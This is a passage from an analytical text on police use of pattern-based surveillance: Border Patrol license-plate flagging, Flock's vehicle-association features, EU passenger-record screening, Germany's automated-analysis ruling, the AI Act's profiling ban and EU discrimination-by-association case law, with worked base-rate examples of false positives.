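Much as SKYNET's analysts searched phone records for people who traveled like couriers, the US Border Patrol searches records of car journeys for people who drive like smugglers. It then asks local police to stop them. In *Border Patrol monitoring drivers and detaining those with 'suspicious' travel patterns*, an Associated Press investigation, Tau and Burke (2025) revealed how the program works. They interviewed eight former officials with direct knowledge of it and reviewed thousands of pages of court and government documents.

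### From wanted cars to unusual journeys

A license plate reader is a roadside camera that photographs passing cars and stores each plate number with the time and place. Police have long checked these numbers against lists of wanted vehicles, each listed for a reason that somebody can state. Greenwood (2026), in *Police using AI to flag 'suspicious' drivers who haven't broken law*, mentions finding stolen cars and developing leads as legitimate uses. Border Patrol also keeps the readings of cars that aren't on these lists, and its software flags vehicles based on their origin, destination and route.

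The agency has its own cameras, many of them hidden in traffic barrels. It can also use a national network run by the Drug Enforcement Administration, license plate readers that local police buy with federal grants, and data from private companies. For a time it could search at least 1,600 readers in 22 states through one company, Flock Safety. Tau and Burke found cameras in metropolitan Detroit and one near Phoenix, more than 120 miles from Mexico.

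The program officially targets people who smuggle drugs or migrants. Border Patrol wrote its own criteria for suspicion, which include taking back roads, driving a rental car and making short trips to the border region. Its software looks for what the agency calls abnormal "patterns of life", and staff then inspect the flagged vehicles. Tau and Burke could not determine how the software defines an odd route or a quick turnaround, so it is unclear whether anyone trained it on known smugglers or wrote rules for it, as DUO did for student grants.

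The software uses unusual journeys as a proxy for smuggling, but many honest people make them too. One former official compared the software to the hunches that agents used to develop in the field. The reasoning is similar, but an agent can have hunches only about the cars on one road, while the program monitors millions of drivers.

### How a flag becomes a traffic stop

Once agents decide that a vehicle is suspicious, they may message a local officer, sometimes in a WhatsApp group. The officer follows the car, stops it when the driver breaks a traffic rule or the officer says the driver broke one, then asks about the journey and tries to search the vehicle. Officers call these "whisper" or "intel" stops, or "wall" stops because they keep the tip separate from the official reason for the stop. Joel Babb, a sheriff's deputy in Bexar County, Texas, testified that he used the phrase "subsequent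 to prior knowledge" in his reports to acknowledge such a tip without revealing much.

In *Police Are Increasingly Pulling People Over Because AI Deems Their Driving Patterns "Suspicious"*, Stanley (2026) collected further cases for the American Civil Liberties Union (ACLU), including one that the driver had never made public. The table shows this driver's case and two from Tau and Burke.

| Driver | Journey | Official reason for the stop | What police found |
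|---|---|---|---|
| Alek Schott, 2022 | Houston to a town near the border and back the next day | Drifting out of his lane | Nothing, after more than an hour |
| Lorenzo Gutierrez Lugo, 2025 | South Carolina to the border city of Brownsville | Driving 50 mph in a 45 mph zone | No contraband, but thousands of dollars in cash |
| Grace Knowles, 2025 | A road trip through several states | Staying in the left lane too long | A pamphlet from a whiskey museum |

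Schott sells oilfield supplies and was on a business trip. Gutierrez Lugo was delivering parcels to families in Mexico, and his employer said the cash came from Latino customers who usually pay that way. Police arrested him on suspicion of money laundering. Prosecutors never charged him and eventually dropped their attempt to keep the money and the truck, but his employer estimates that he spent $20,000 on legal fees. If Border Patrol counts arrests like this one as successes, its record will improve whenever officers stop someone carrying a lot of cash.

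The account of Knowles's stop comes from her own memory. She said the officer told her he was with the FBI, and Stanley thinks the stop may have come from the Border Patrol program. The officer suspected her of lying about visiting New Orleans because his software had no sightings of her car there, and he used the pamphlet to check her story. A gap in the camera network or a missed reading therefore counted as evidence against her.

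Other cases are even further from the stated target. Stanley writes that border officers questioned a Californian grandmother about how much time she spent at local casinos, apparently because of her driving patterns. Police also targeted a man for driving back and forth between Wisconsin, his home state, and Michigan, where marijuana is legal.

People who live near the border are especially exposed to these stops because their ordinary errands are trips to the border region. The Markup's *He saw an abandoned trailer* (2026) quotes a researcher as saying that hidden license plate readers in southern California collect data mainly on local residents. A feature that picks out people with homes, relatives or customers near Mexico could also become a proxy for being Latino. The published cases make this plausible but can't show how strong the effect is.

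### Cars seen together

Flock Safety sells similar functions directly to police. *Surveillance Company Flock Now Using AI to Report Us to Police* (Stanley, 2025) quotes a February 2025 company press release saying that Flock's Multi-State Insights feature alerts police "when suspect vehicles have been detected in multiple states". Flock reasons that human trafficking, drug trafficking and organized shoplifting often involve crossing state lines. But very few of the people who cross state lines are traffickers, even if nearly all traffickers do so.

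The phrase "suspect vehicles" is ambiguous. If police must already suspect a vehicle before Flock tracks it across states, the feature helps an existing investigation. Stanley instead reads the press release as describing software that creates the suspicion. Flock urges police to use a related product to "detect patterns of suspicious activity across cities and states", which supports his reading but doesn't prove it.

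Another function, which Flock calls Linked Vehicles or Convoy Search, finds "vehicles frequently seen together". Smugglers sometimes travel with a second car, so this could help police who have already identified one of the two. But it also makes association a feature, so a driver can come under suspicion because cameras often record their car near someone else's, even if their own journeys are not unusual.

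Strangers can easily produce such a link. Suppose two people commute on the same road and pass the same camera twice a day, 20 days a month, each at a random moment in the same 20-minute window. They have about a 10% chance of passing within a minute of each other on each trip, so the camera would record them together about four times a month. They resemble the "familiar strangers" in the Copenhagen phone study. Requiring the pair to appear together at several distant cameras would remove most such coincidences, but it would still link relatives, colleagues who share a route, and people who drive to the same church or protest.

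### No published error rates

Neither Border Patrol nor Flock has published an error rate for these functions. Nobody outside the agency knows how many drivers police have stopped because of the program, or how many of those drivers were smuggling.

The available figures are anecdotal and conflict. A former agent who worked on pattern detection in California told Tau and Burke that the method led to contraband 85% of the time once he had learned which patterns to look for. A former official in another sector knew of no successful seizure based solely on plate patterns. After finding nothing in Schott's truck, Babb told him that "nine times out of 10, this is what happens", though he may have meant all his unit's searches, not only those that followed a tip.

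An example with invented numbers shows what these claims would require. Suppose cameras record a million vehicles in a month, 1,000 of them smuggling, and that 60% of the smugglers and 2% of other drivers make a quick trip to the border and back. Among drivers who make that trip, 30% of smugglers and 10% of others use a rental car. Assume also that each flagged vehicle is linked to one vehicle that is not yet on the list. The linked driver has a 20% chance of being a smuggler if the flagged driver is one, and a 0.1% chance otherwise.

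| Rule | Smugglers flagged | Others flagged | Share who are smugglers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Quick trip to the border | 600 | 19,980 | 2.9% |
| Quick trip in a rental car | 180 | 1,998 | 8.3% |
| Quick trip, plus every linked vehicle | 740 | 40,420 | 1.8% |

Adding rental cars as a criterion shortens the list, but about 11 in 12 of the people on it are still innocent. Adding linked vehicles doubles the list and finds 140 more smugglers, but 97% of the people it adds are there because of a link to an innocent driver.

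For the quick-trip rule to be right 85% of the time, it could flag only about one innocent driver in 9,400, instead of one in 50. To be right even 10% of the time, it could flag only about one in 185. But the former agent's figure could still be true of the stops he requested. An experienced agent might look through thousands of flags and request stops for only a few dozen drivers he has other reasons to suspect. The 85% would then measure his judgment, not the software's accuracy, and it would not apply to an agency that acted on many more of the flags.

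The documented cases can't fill the gap, because they are not a random sample. Laperruque (2026) points out in *'Synthetic Suspicion' and the Perils of AI-Prompted Police Actions* that the real reason for these stops emerged only when drivers asked questions or went to court. An innocent driver whom police delay for ten minutes will probably never learn about the flag, and a smuggler who pleads guilty may not either.

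### Financial records

In September 2026, 404 Media's *A Secretive DHS 'Predictive Policing' Unit is Analyzing Americans' Financial Habits* reported that Border Patrol also selects drivers by how they handle money. Its Predictive Intelligence Targeting Teams pass tips to local police about people they do not suspect of any particular crime. 404 Media identified teams in two of the agency's 20 sectors, one on each border.

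In the main case, summarized in Gizmodo's *The U.S. Government Is Using Your Financial Data*, an analyst reviewed databases on Kyle Olson, who was driving across Montana in May, and reported "financial activity patterns commonly associated with illicit narcotics activity". A highway patrol sergeant then stopped Olson, officially for an obstructed license plate. Authorities charged him with driving under the influence and later with possession with intent to distribute, for marijuana found in his vehicle.

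This stop did turn up what the analyst was looking for. But the analyst had also read Olson's arrest and criminal history, so the case can't show whether the financial pattern added anything. Customs and Border Protection (CBP), Border Patrol's parent agency, refused to tell 404 Media which financial activity it monitors or whether it gets warrants. CBP may not need warrants for some records, because the Supreme Court held in 1976 that people have a weaker claim to privacy in records they have handed to a bank (the third-party doctrine).

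### What CBP and Flock say

CBP told Tau and Burke that plate readers help it identify threats and disrupt criminal networks. It said that its use of the readers is governed by a strict policy framework, federal law and the Constitution, and that Border Patrol can legally operate anywhere in the country. It declined to describe specific operations, citing national security. In a dispute over public records in Texas, it argued that disclosure would help people avoid detection.

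That is a good reason to hide a camera's location, and perhaps the exact criteria, but not to withhold the number of stops or the share that found contraband, since those figures would not help a smuggler choose a route. Chicago's police at least released a list of features and an anonymized file of scores.

Flock said in 2025 that it had paused its pilot programs with CBP "for now", and that federal agencies could search for vehicles wanted in connection with a crime. The statement addresses the complaint about sharing data with CBP, but not the complaint about alerts police get from Flock's own pattern functions.

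### Whether an alert can justify a stop

Police arrange most of these stops so that they don't need the alert to justify them. In *Whren v. United States* (1996), the Supreme Court held that police may stop a driver if they have good grounds to think the driver has broken a traffic rule, whatever their real motive. The alert matters more once the stop has begun. Under *Rodriguez v. United States* (2015), officers can't prolong a traffic stop to wait for a drug dog unless they have reasonable suspicion of another crime, based on specific facts that they can explain.

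Facts that are innocent on their own can together create reasonable suspicion. In *United States v. Sokolow* (1989), those facts included paying cash for plane tickets and flying from Hawaii to Miami for only two days. Police may also rely on another agency's bulletin if that agency had reasonable suspicion, as the Court held in *United States v. Hensley* (1985). A judge could therefore give some weight to a flag if Border Patrol was willing to explain the facts behind it. An unexplained flag should carry very little weight, and an officer who leaves the tip out of his report can hardly cite it to justify the stop.

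Schott's case shows how officers can get around this. When Schott refused a search, Babb called for a dog. Reason's *Cops used AI surveillance to detain an innocent Texas driver* (2026) reports that body camera footage shows the handler gesturing upward before the dog put its paws on the truck, which the handler recorded as an alert. Schott's dashcam showed that he had never drifted out of his lane.

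On September 28, 2026, a federal jury found Bexar County liable. *Federal jury finds Texas county liable in surveillance-linked traffic stop case* (Putman, 2026) reports that the verdict centered on evidence that the traffic violation never happened and that the stop resulted from a county policy or custom. The verdict does not change *Whren*. If Schott had drifted, Babb could lawfully have stopped him for it, even though the real reason was Schott's overnight trip.

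Federal judges disagree about whether police need a warrant to look up a car's past movements. On October 1, a judge in Oklahoma threw out evidence from a drug case because a deputy had searched Flock's records without a warrant. Police1's *Judge rules Okla. deputy's warrantless ALPR search violated Fourth Amendment* (2026) reports that the deputy had begun following a rental car only because it had California plates. A judge in California had ruled in September that a Flock query is not a search under the Fourth Amendment, according to Reason's *Judge says warrantless Flock search violated driver's Fourth Amendment rights* (2026).

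The Oklahoma ruling does not bind other courts, and most earlier decisions went the other way. But according to *Oklahoma judge's Flock ruling shows the power of Supreme Court's digital evidence decision* (Smalley, 2026), the ruling draws heavily on *Chatrie*, the June 2026 Supreme Court decision that the Fourth Amendment limits police searches of past cell phone locations. If other judges follow the Oklahoma ruling, Border Patrol's program will be hard to defend, because it analyzes the movements of millions of cars, while the deputy in the Oklahoma case looked up only one.

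In November 2025, Senator Markey wrote to CBP asking for details of its license plate reader program. OPB's *Lawmakers question legality of Border Patrol license plate reader program* (2025) quotes his warning about "unchecked government power". That year, Congress allocated $450 million over four years to the grants that help local police buy plate readers, up from $342 million over the previous four. California and Illinois forbid their police to share plate data with federal immigration authorities, but Tau and Burke found that some counties in those states had reported looking up plates for CBP.

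## Air passenger screening and European limits on judging people by association

European police also search for suspicious journeys, using airline bookings instead of license plates. In 2022 the EU's highest court set detailed rules for this screening in *Ligue des droits humains*, a case brought by the Belgian human rights group of that name. A German ruling, the EU's AI Act and several judgments on discrimination also limit how far authorities and companies can judge people by their traits or contacts. These rules give more protection to people linked to an ethnic minority or another protected group than to people linked to a suspect.

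### From a booking to a police check

An airline's passenger name record (PNR) lists a trip's dates and route, the payment method, the baggage and the other people on the booking. An EU directive requires airlines to send these records to a national passenger information unit for every flight between the EU and the rest of the world. The stated target is people who may be involved in terrorism or serious crime.

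Software compares each record with police databases, which can only find people the police already know about, and with criteria meant to find others. In its proposal for the directive, the European Commission gave the purpose of the criteria as "to identify 'unknown' suspects" (quoted in Thönnes, 2021). An official reviews each match by hand before the unit passes it to the police.

In 2018 and 2019, manual reviews rejected at least five of every six people the software had picked out, according to Commission figures cited by the Court of Justice of the European Union. Precision was 17% at most, and that figure is generous because it counts a match as correct if it survives the review, whether or not the passenger is guilty. If a third of those who survived were guilty, only one match in 18 would be right. The figures also combine database matches with criteria matches, so they can't be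 used to measure how well the criteria work.

The Court upheld the directive anyway. It noted that the screening had found some passengers who posed a risk, and it relied on the manual reviews to catch the errors. The police may not take action that significantly affects a passenger based only on the software's match. States must also give reviewers clear, objective standards, and the units must keep records of their reviews.

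### What the criteria may contain

The criteria must single out people whom the police could reasonably suspect of terrorism or serious crime. The Court said the criteria can cover passengers' behavior while preparing for and making a trip, and must take account of exonerating as well as incriminating circumstances. For example, a last-minute ticket might count against a passenger, but a family funeral might explain it.

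The directive forbids criteria based on race, ethnic origin, religion, political opinions, health or sexual orientation, among other traits, but not those based on sex, age or nationality. The Court read this as a ban on indirect as well as direct discrimination, so even a neutrally worded criterion must not put people with one of the listed traits at a particular disadvantage. The Court mentioned no exception for criteria that predict well, whereas a company can usually try to justify indirect discrimination.

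Taken literally, this would rule out many useful criteria. For example, a criterion that flagged short return trips to Morocco would mainly affect people with Moroccan relatives, even if it predicted drug smuggling well. The units would also find it hard to detect such effects, because the directive forbids them to process data that reveal ethnic origin.

### Why software may not rewrite the criteria

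The directive calls the criteria "pre-determined". The Court concluded that this rules out self-learning systems that can change the criteria or their weights without human intervention or review. The Court also reasoned that if nobody can tell why a program matched a passenger, an official can't properly review the match and the passenger can't show in court that it was discriminatory.

The Court's rule blocks one path to specification drift. A self-learning system would probably learn from the officials' reviews. Suppose it produces 1,000 matches on each of two air routes, and 100 passengers on each route deserve a closer look. The officials forward all 200, plus 50 blameless passengers from the route they trust less. The software would record a success rate of 15% on that route and 10% on the other, and give the less trusted route more weight. Its effective target would shift toward people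 the officials find suspicious, without anyone deciding that it should. Under the rule, someone would at least have to approve the new weight.

Other kinds of drift can continue. The wording seems to allow a model that learns from past cases and then stays fixed until officials approve a new version, provided they can explain its matches. Explaining them would be difficult with a model like Rotterdam's, which used 500 decision trees. Officials can also approve bad criteria and leave them in place, as DUO did with its three criteria for student grants.

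The Court therefore requires regular reviews of the criteria, partly to reduce false positives. This is sensible when five in six matches are wrong, but a unit that looked only at false positives could itself cause the targeting to drift. In the smuggling example, the rule with the fewest errors no longer targeted smugglers who worked alone.

### Whether fixed criteria miss new threats

The security argument against fixed criteria is that terrorists and smugglers change their methods, so criteria based on past plots will miss new ones. According to a Council of the European Union document on which flights to screen, some governments have made the related argument that the terrorist threat is hard to quantify and rarely limited to a specific period.

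The Court's rule requires officials to update the criteria as circumstances change. But after criminals change their methods, the criteria stay out of date until the next review. How much this delay matters depends on how quickly software could learn the new method. Suppose officials revise the criteria six months after the change, and software needs ten confirmed cases to learn it. The software would adapt sooner only if tips and searches produced those cases in less than six months.

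| Confirmed cases of the new method | Time until the software has ten | Head start over the officials |
|---|---|---|
| 20 a month | 2 weeks | 5½ months |
| 2 a month | 5 months | 1 month |
| 1 a year | 10 years | None |

The argument is therefore fairly strong for common crimes such as drug smuggling, but weak for terrorism, where an official can write a new criterion after a single attack. Even for smuggling, monthly reviews would cut the head start in the first row to about two weeks, and the Court set no minimum interval between reviews.

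Software could also look for unusual passengers without any confirmed cases to learn from. Suppose ten of a million passengers are involved in a new kind of plot, and the software flags the most unusual 0.1%, or 1,000 people. Even if all ten were among them, 99% of the flags would be wrong, much worse than five in six.

Agencies might also worry that criminals will learn the criteria and avoid matching them. The Court partly allowed for this by letting officials withhold the criteria while they handle a passenger's case, as long as the passenger can understand how the screening works. If the passenger sues, the judge must be able to examine the criteria, and so must the passenger unless state security is at stake.

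### Witnesses and accident victims in German police files

The Federal Constitutional Court's *Automated data analysis* (2023) concerned laws in the German states of Hesse and Hamburg that let the police link their databases and search them for connections between people. Hamburg had not yet used its law. Police in Hesse used Palantir software in about 14,000 cases a year. In 12,000 of those cases, they were trying to prevent future crimes rather than avert a danger they had already identified. The court ruled only on this preventive use.

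The Hessian system automatically took in the police's case files, which include people who reported a crime, witnessed one or had a traffic accident. At the hearing, the state's interior ministry said it did not leave such people out because nobody in the files was "uninvolved". It said a person became involved as soon as the police documented anything about them. On that definition, "involved" means only that the police have a record of someone, regardless of what that person has done.

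The German judges objected that people could become targets of an investigation without having given any cause for suspicion. They held that the police may use such far-reaching analysis only when specific facts point to a danger to life, liberty or something similarly important. Legislators can allow it earlier only if they tightly limit the data and methods and explicitly rule out self-learning systems. In other cases, the police may use self-learning systems with special safeguards. The EU court's bar on self-learning depends on the word "pre-determined" in a directive about air passengers, so it doesn't automatically extend to other police software. The German limits come from the constitution and apply to police data generally.

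*Legislation in Hesse and Hamburg regarding automated data analysis* (2023), the Federal Constitutional Court's summary of its ruling, reports that the state governments called automated analysis essential. They said police investigating terrorism and organized crime face more and more data, which they can't search in time by conventional means. The court accepted that the analysis could turn up evidence the police would otherwise miss. It also acknowledged that an open search, which looks for statistical oddities instead of starting from the facts of a case, is more likely to detect signs of danger. But the court considered such a search more intrusive because it can connect a person to a danger when nothing previously linked them.

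Legislators used the ruling as a guide to what they could still allow. Bäuerle (2026), in *Neues Spiel, neues Glück*, describes a wave of state and federal legislation since then and reports that two of the new laws already face constitutional complaints. Police in several states now use automated analysis, and the government wants to extend it to the federal police. Rohrbach (2026), in *Wegducken vor den Fragen des digitalen Zeitalters*, objects that the bills leave important questions about discrimination and human control unanswered.

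Botta (2026), in *Verfassungswidrige Superdatenbank*, argues that the police violate people's rights by pooling the data, even before anyone runs a search. The pool permanently combines records on suspects, victims, witnesses and bystanders, and the laws set no time limits for storing them. Restricting searches alone is unlikely to meet this objection, because the bystanders stay in the pool whatever the police look for.

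### The AI Act's ban on predicting crime from profiles

Police analysis tools of this kind usually count as high-risk under the EU's AI Act, according to Pfeffer's *Die neue DNA des Polizeirechts* (2026). The Act allows high-risk systems but imposes requirements such as human oversight. It bans the narrower practice of using AI to assess or predict the risk that a person will commit a criminal offense "based solely on" profiling them or assessing their personality traits and characteristics. Profiling means automatically processing personal data to evaluate someone, for example to predict their behavior. The ban also covers selling a system for this purpose. It took effect on February 2, 2025, according to *Prohibited practices*, a guide by the German regulator Bundesnetzagentur.

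The ban does not apply to AI that supports a human assessment of whether someone is involved in a crime, if that assessment already rests on objective, verifiable facts directly linked to criminal activity. The European Commission published non-binding guidelines on the ban two days after it took effect. *Red Lines under the EU AI Act*, an analysis by the Future of Privacy Forum, a data protection think tank, explains that under the guidelines' reading of "solely", an agency can't escape the ban by adding a token fact to a profile. Any additional element must be real, substantial and meaningful. The guidelines also count it as profiling when a system predicts that people will commit offenses because others have committed similar ones.

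The ban still has large gaps. The guidelines exclude predictions about places, companies and administrative offenses, and the Act itself does not cover systems used only for national security or the military. Few of the systems described earlier would clearly have violated the ban. Lavender is a military system, and Chicago's first list predicted who would be killed, not who would commit a crime. The ban probably would not have covered DUO's rule either, because the Act's definition of AI leaves out rules that people write entirely by hand.

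A phone call to a smuggler is an objective, verifiable fact, but whether it is "directly linked" to criminal activity depends on what the two people discussed. A call about a shipment should qualify, but not a family call to a cousin who happens to smuggle. If agencies could treat every call to a smuggler as qualifying, they could score people almost entirely on their contacts without violating the ban.

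National authorities enforce the ban and can impose fines of up to €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. The Future of Privacy Forum calls this arrangement highly fragmented. Its analysis also discusses OxRec, an algorithm that Dutch probation officers used about 44,000 times a year to predict reoffending. After an investigation found that OxRec misjudged the risk in a quarter of cases, the justice ministry told the probation service to fix it or stop using it. The findings concerned outdated data, privacy law and the risk of discrimination. The ban might not have stopped OxRec, because a probation officer who combines a score with a record of convictions probably falls within the exception.

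### People who suffer for someone else's trait

EU discrimination law can protect people who don't have a protected trait themselves. In *Coleman* (2008), a British legal secretary said her employer had called her lazy for wanting time off to care for her disabled son, but had given time off to parents of non-disabled children. The Court of Justice held that the ban on direct disability discrimination at work covers an employee treated worse because of her child's disability.

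*CHEZ* (2015) concerned a Bulgarian electricity company that mounted its meters six or seven meters above the ground in a mostly Roma district, but at 1.7 meters elsewhere. The company said it wanted to prevent tampering and illegal connections, but it treated everyone who lived or worked in the district as a suspect. A shopkeeper there who was not Roma complained that she could not read her meter. The Court held that she could rely on the ban on ethnic discrimination because she suffered the same disadvantage as her Roma neighbors. The case did not involve a classifier, but a fraud model that used postcodes could also end up targeting everyone in a neighborhood.

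The Court of Justice of the European Union extended this protection in *Bervidi*. Its press release *Discrimination at work* (2025) describes a station operator who repeatedly asked for fixed working hours so that she could care for her disabled son. The Court held that the ban on indirect discrimination also protects parents in her position, and that employers may have to adapt their working conditions. The law firm Plesner's commentary, *The European Court of Justice extends protection against discrimination by association*, says it had been unresolved whether the ban covered such cases. The ruling matters for classifiers because they often do harm through neutral features. For instance, a scheduling model that penalized staff for refusing late shifts could disadvantage the parents of disabled children without any data on disability.

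Wachter (2019), in *Affinity Profiling and Discrimination by Association in Online Behavioural Advertising*, applies the idea of discrimination by association to companies that group people by assumed interests. Wachter argues that if a platform treats people worse because it associates them with a protected group, it should not matter whether the platform recorded their ethnicity or only an "affinity" for a certain culture. The Oxford Internet Institute's *Public at risk of discrimination from online behavioural advertising* gives the example of advertisers who infer, perhaps wrongly, that a user with many LGBTQ+ friends is also LGBTQ+, and exclude the user for that reason.

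Wachter's argument would matter a lot when most of the guesses are wrong. If a company refused to hire all 367 men labeled gay in the *Gaydar* example, a law that protected only gay men would cover 27 of them. Under her reading, all 367 could complain, and the gay men could do so without revealing their orientation.

*CHEZ* supports Wachter's reading better than *Coleman* or *Bervidi*, which both concerned a mother and her child. The shopkeeper in *CHEZ* only had to share a district with Roma people, and needed no personal tie to any of them. But Wachter also identifies gaps in the law. EU rules against discrimination based on sexual orientation or religion apply mainly to work, so they would not stop a shop from offering worse prices to people with gay friends, though national law might. People who never see an advertisement are also unlikely to know they have anything to complain about.

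### When the link is to a suspect

People under suspicion are not a protected group, so the law on discrimination by association does not directly protect their friends and relatives. Suppose a bank closes the accounts of everyone who has sent money to a person under investigation, and 1,000 of these customers have done nothing wrong. If 800 of them belong to an ethnic minority that makes up a tenth of the bank's customers, those 800 could claim indirect discrimination, and after *CHEZ* the other 200 could argue that they suffered alongside the minority. The bank would then have to justify its rule. If the 1,000 had the same ethnic mix as the bank's other customers, none of them would have such a claim, though they would have lost their accounts for the same reason.

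Police action is harder to challenge in this way, because the directives behind *Coleman*, *CHEZ* and *Bervidi* cover areas such as jobs and services but not most policing. Friends and relatives of suspects depend more on privacy law and on rules about when the police may act. The passenger records judgment helps them a little, because the Court limited the contact details that airlines may send to those of the passenger. The passenger records directive could have also allowed details of whoever booked the ticket or of an emergency contact. The records can still show who is traveling on the same booking, so the software still receives information about a passenger's companions.

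The German ruling protects anyone whose data the police analyze, but it treats close contact with a suspect as a legitimate reason to include someone. The judges suggested that legislators could make the analysis less intrusive by limiting it to suspected offenders and their close contacts. Under such a law, the police would have to leave out a stranger who witnessed a car accident but could include a suspect's brother, even if they had no more reason to suspect the brother than the witness.
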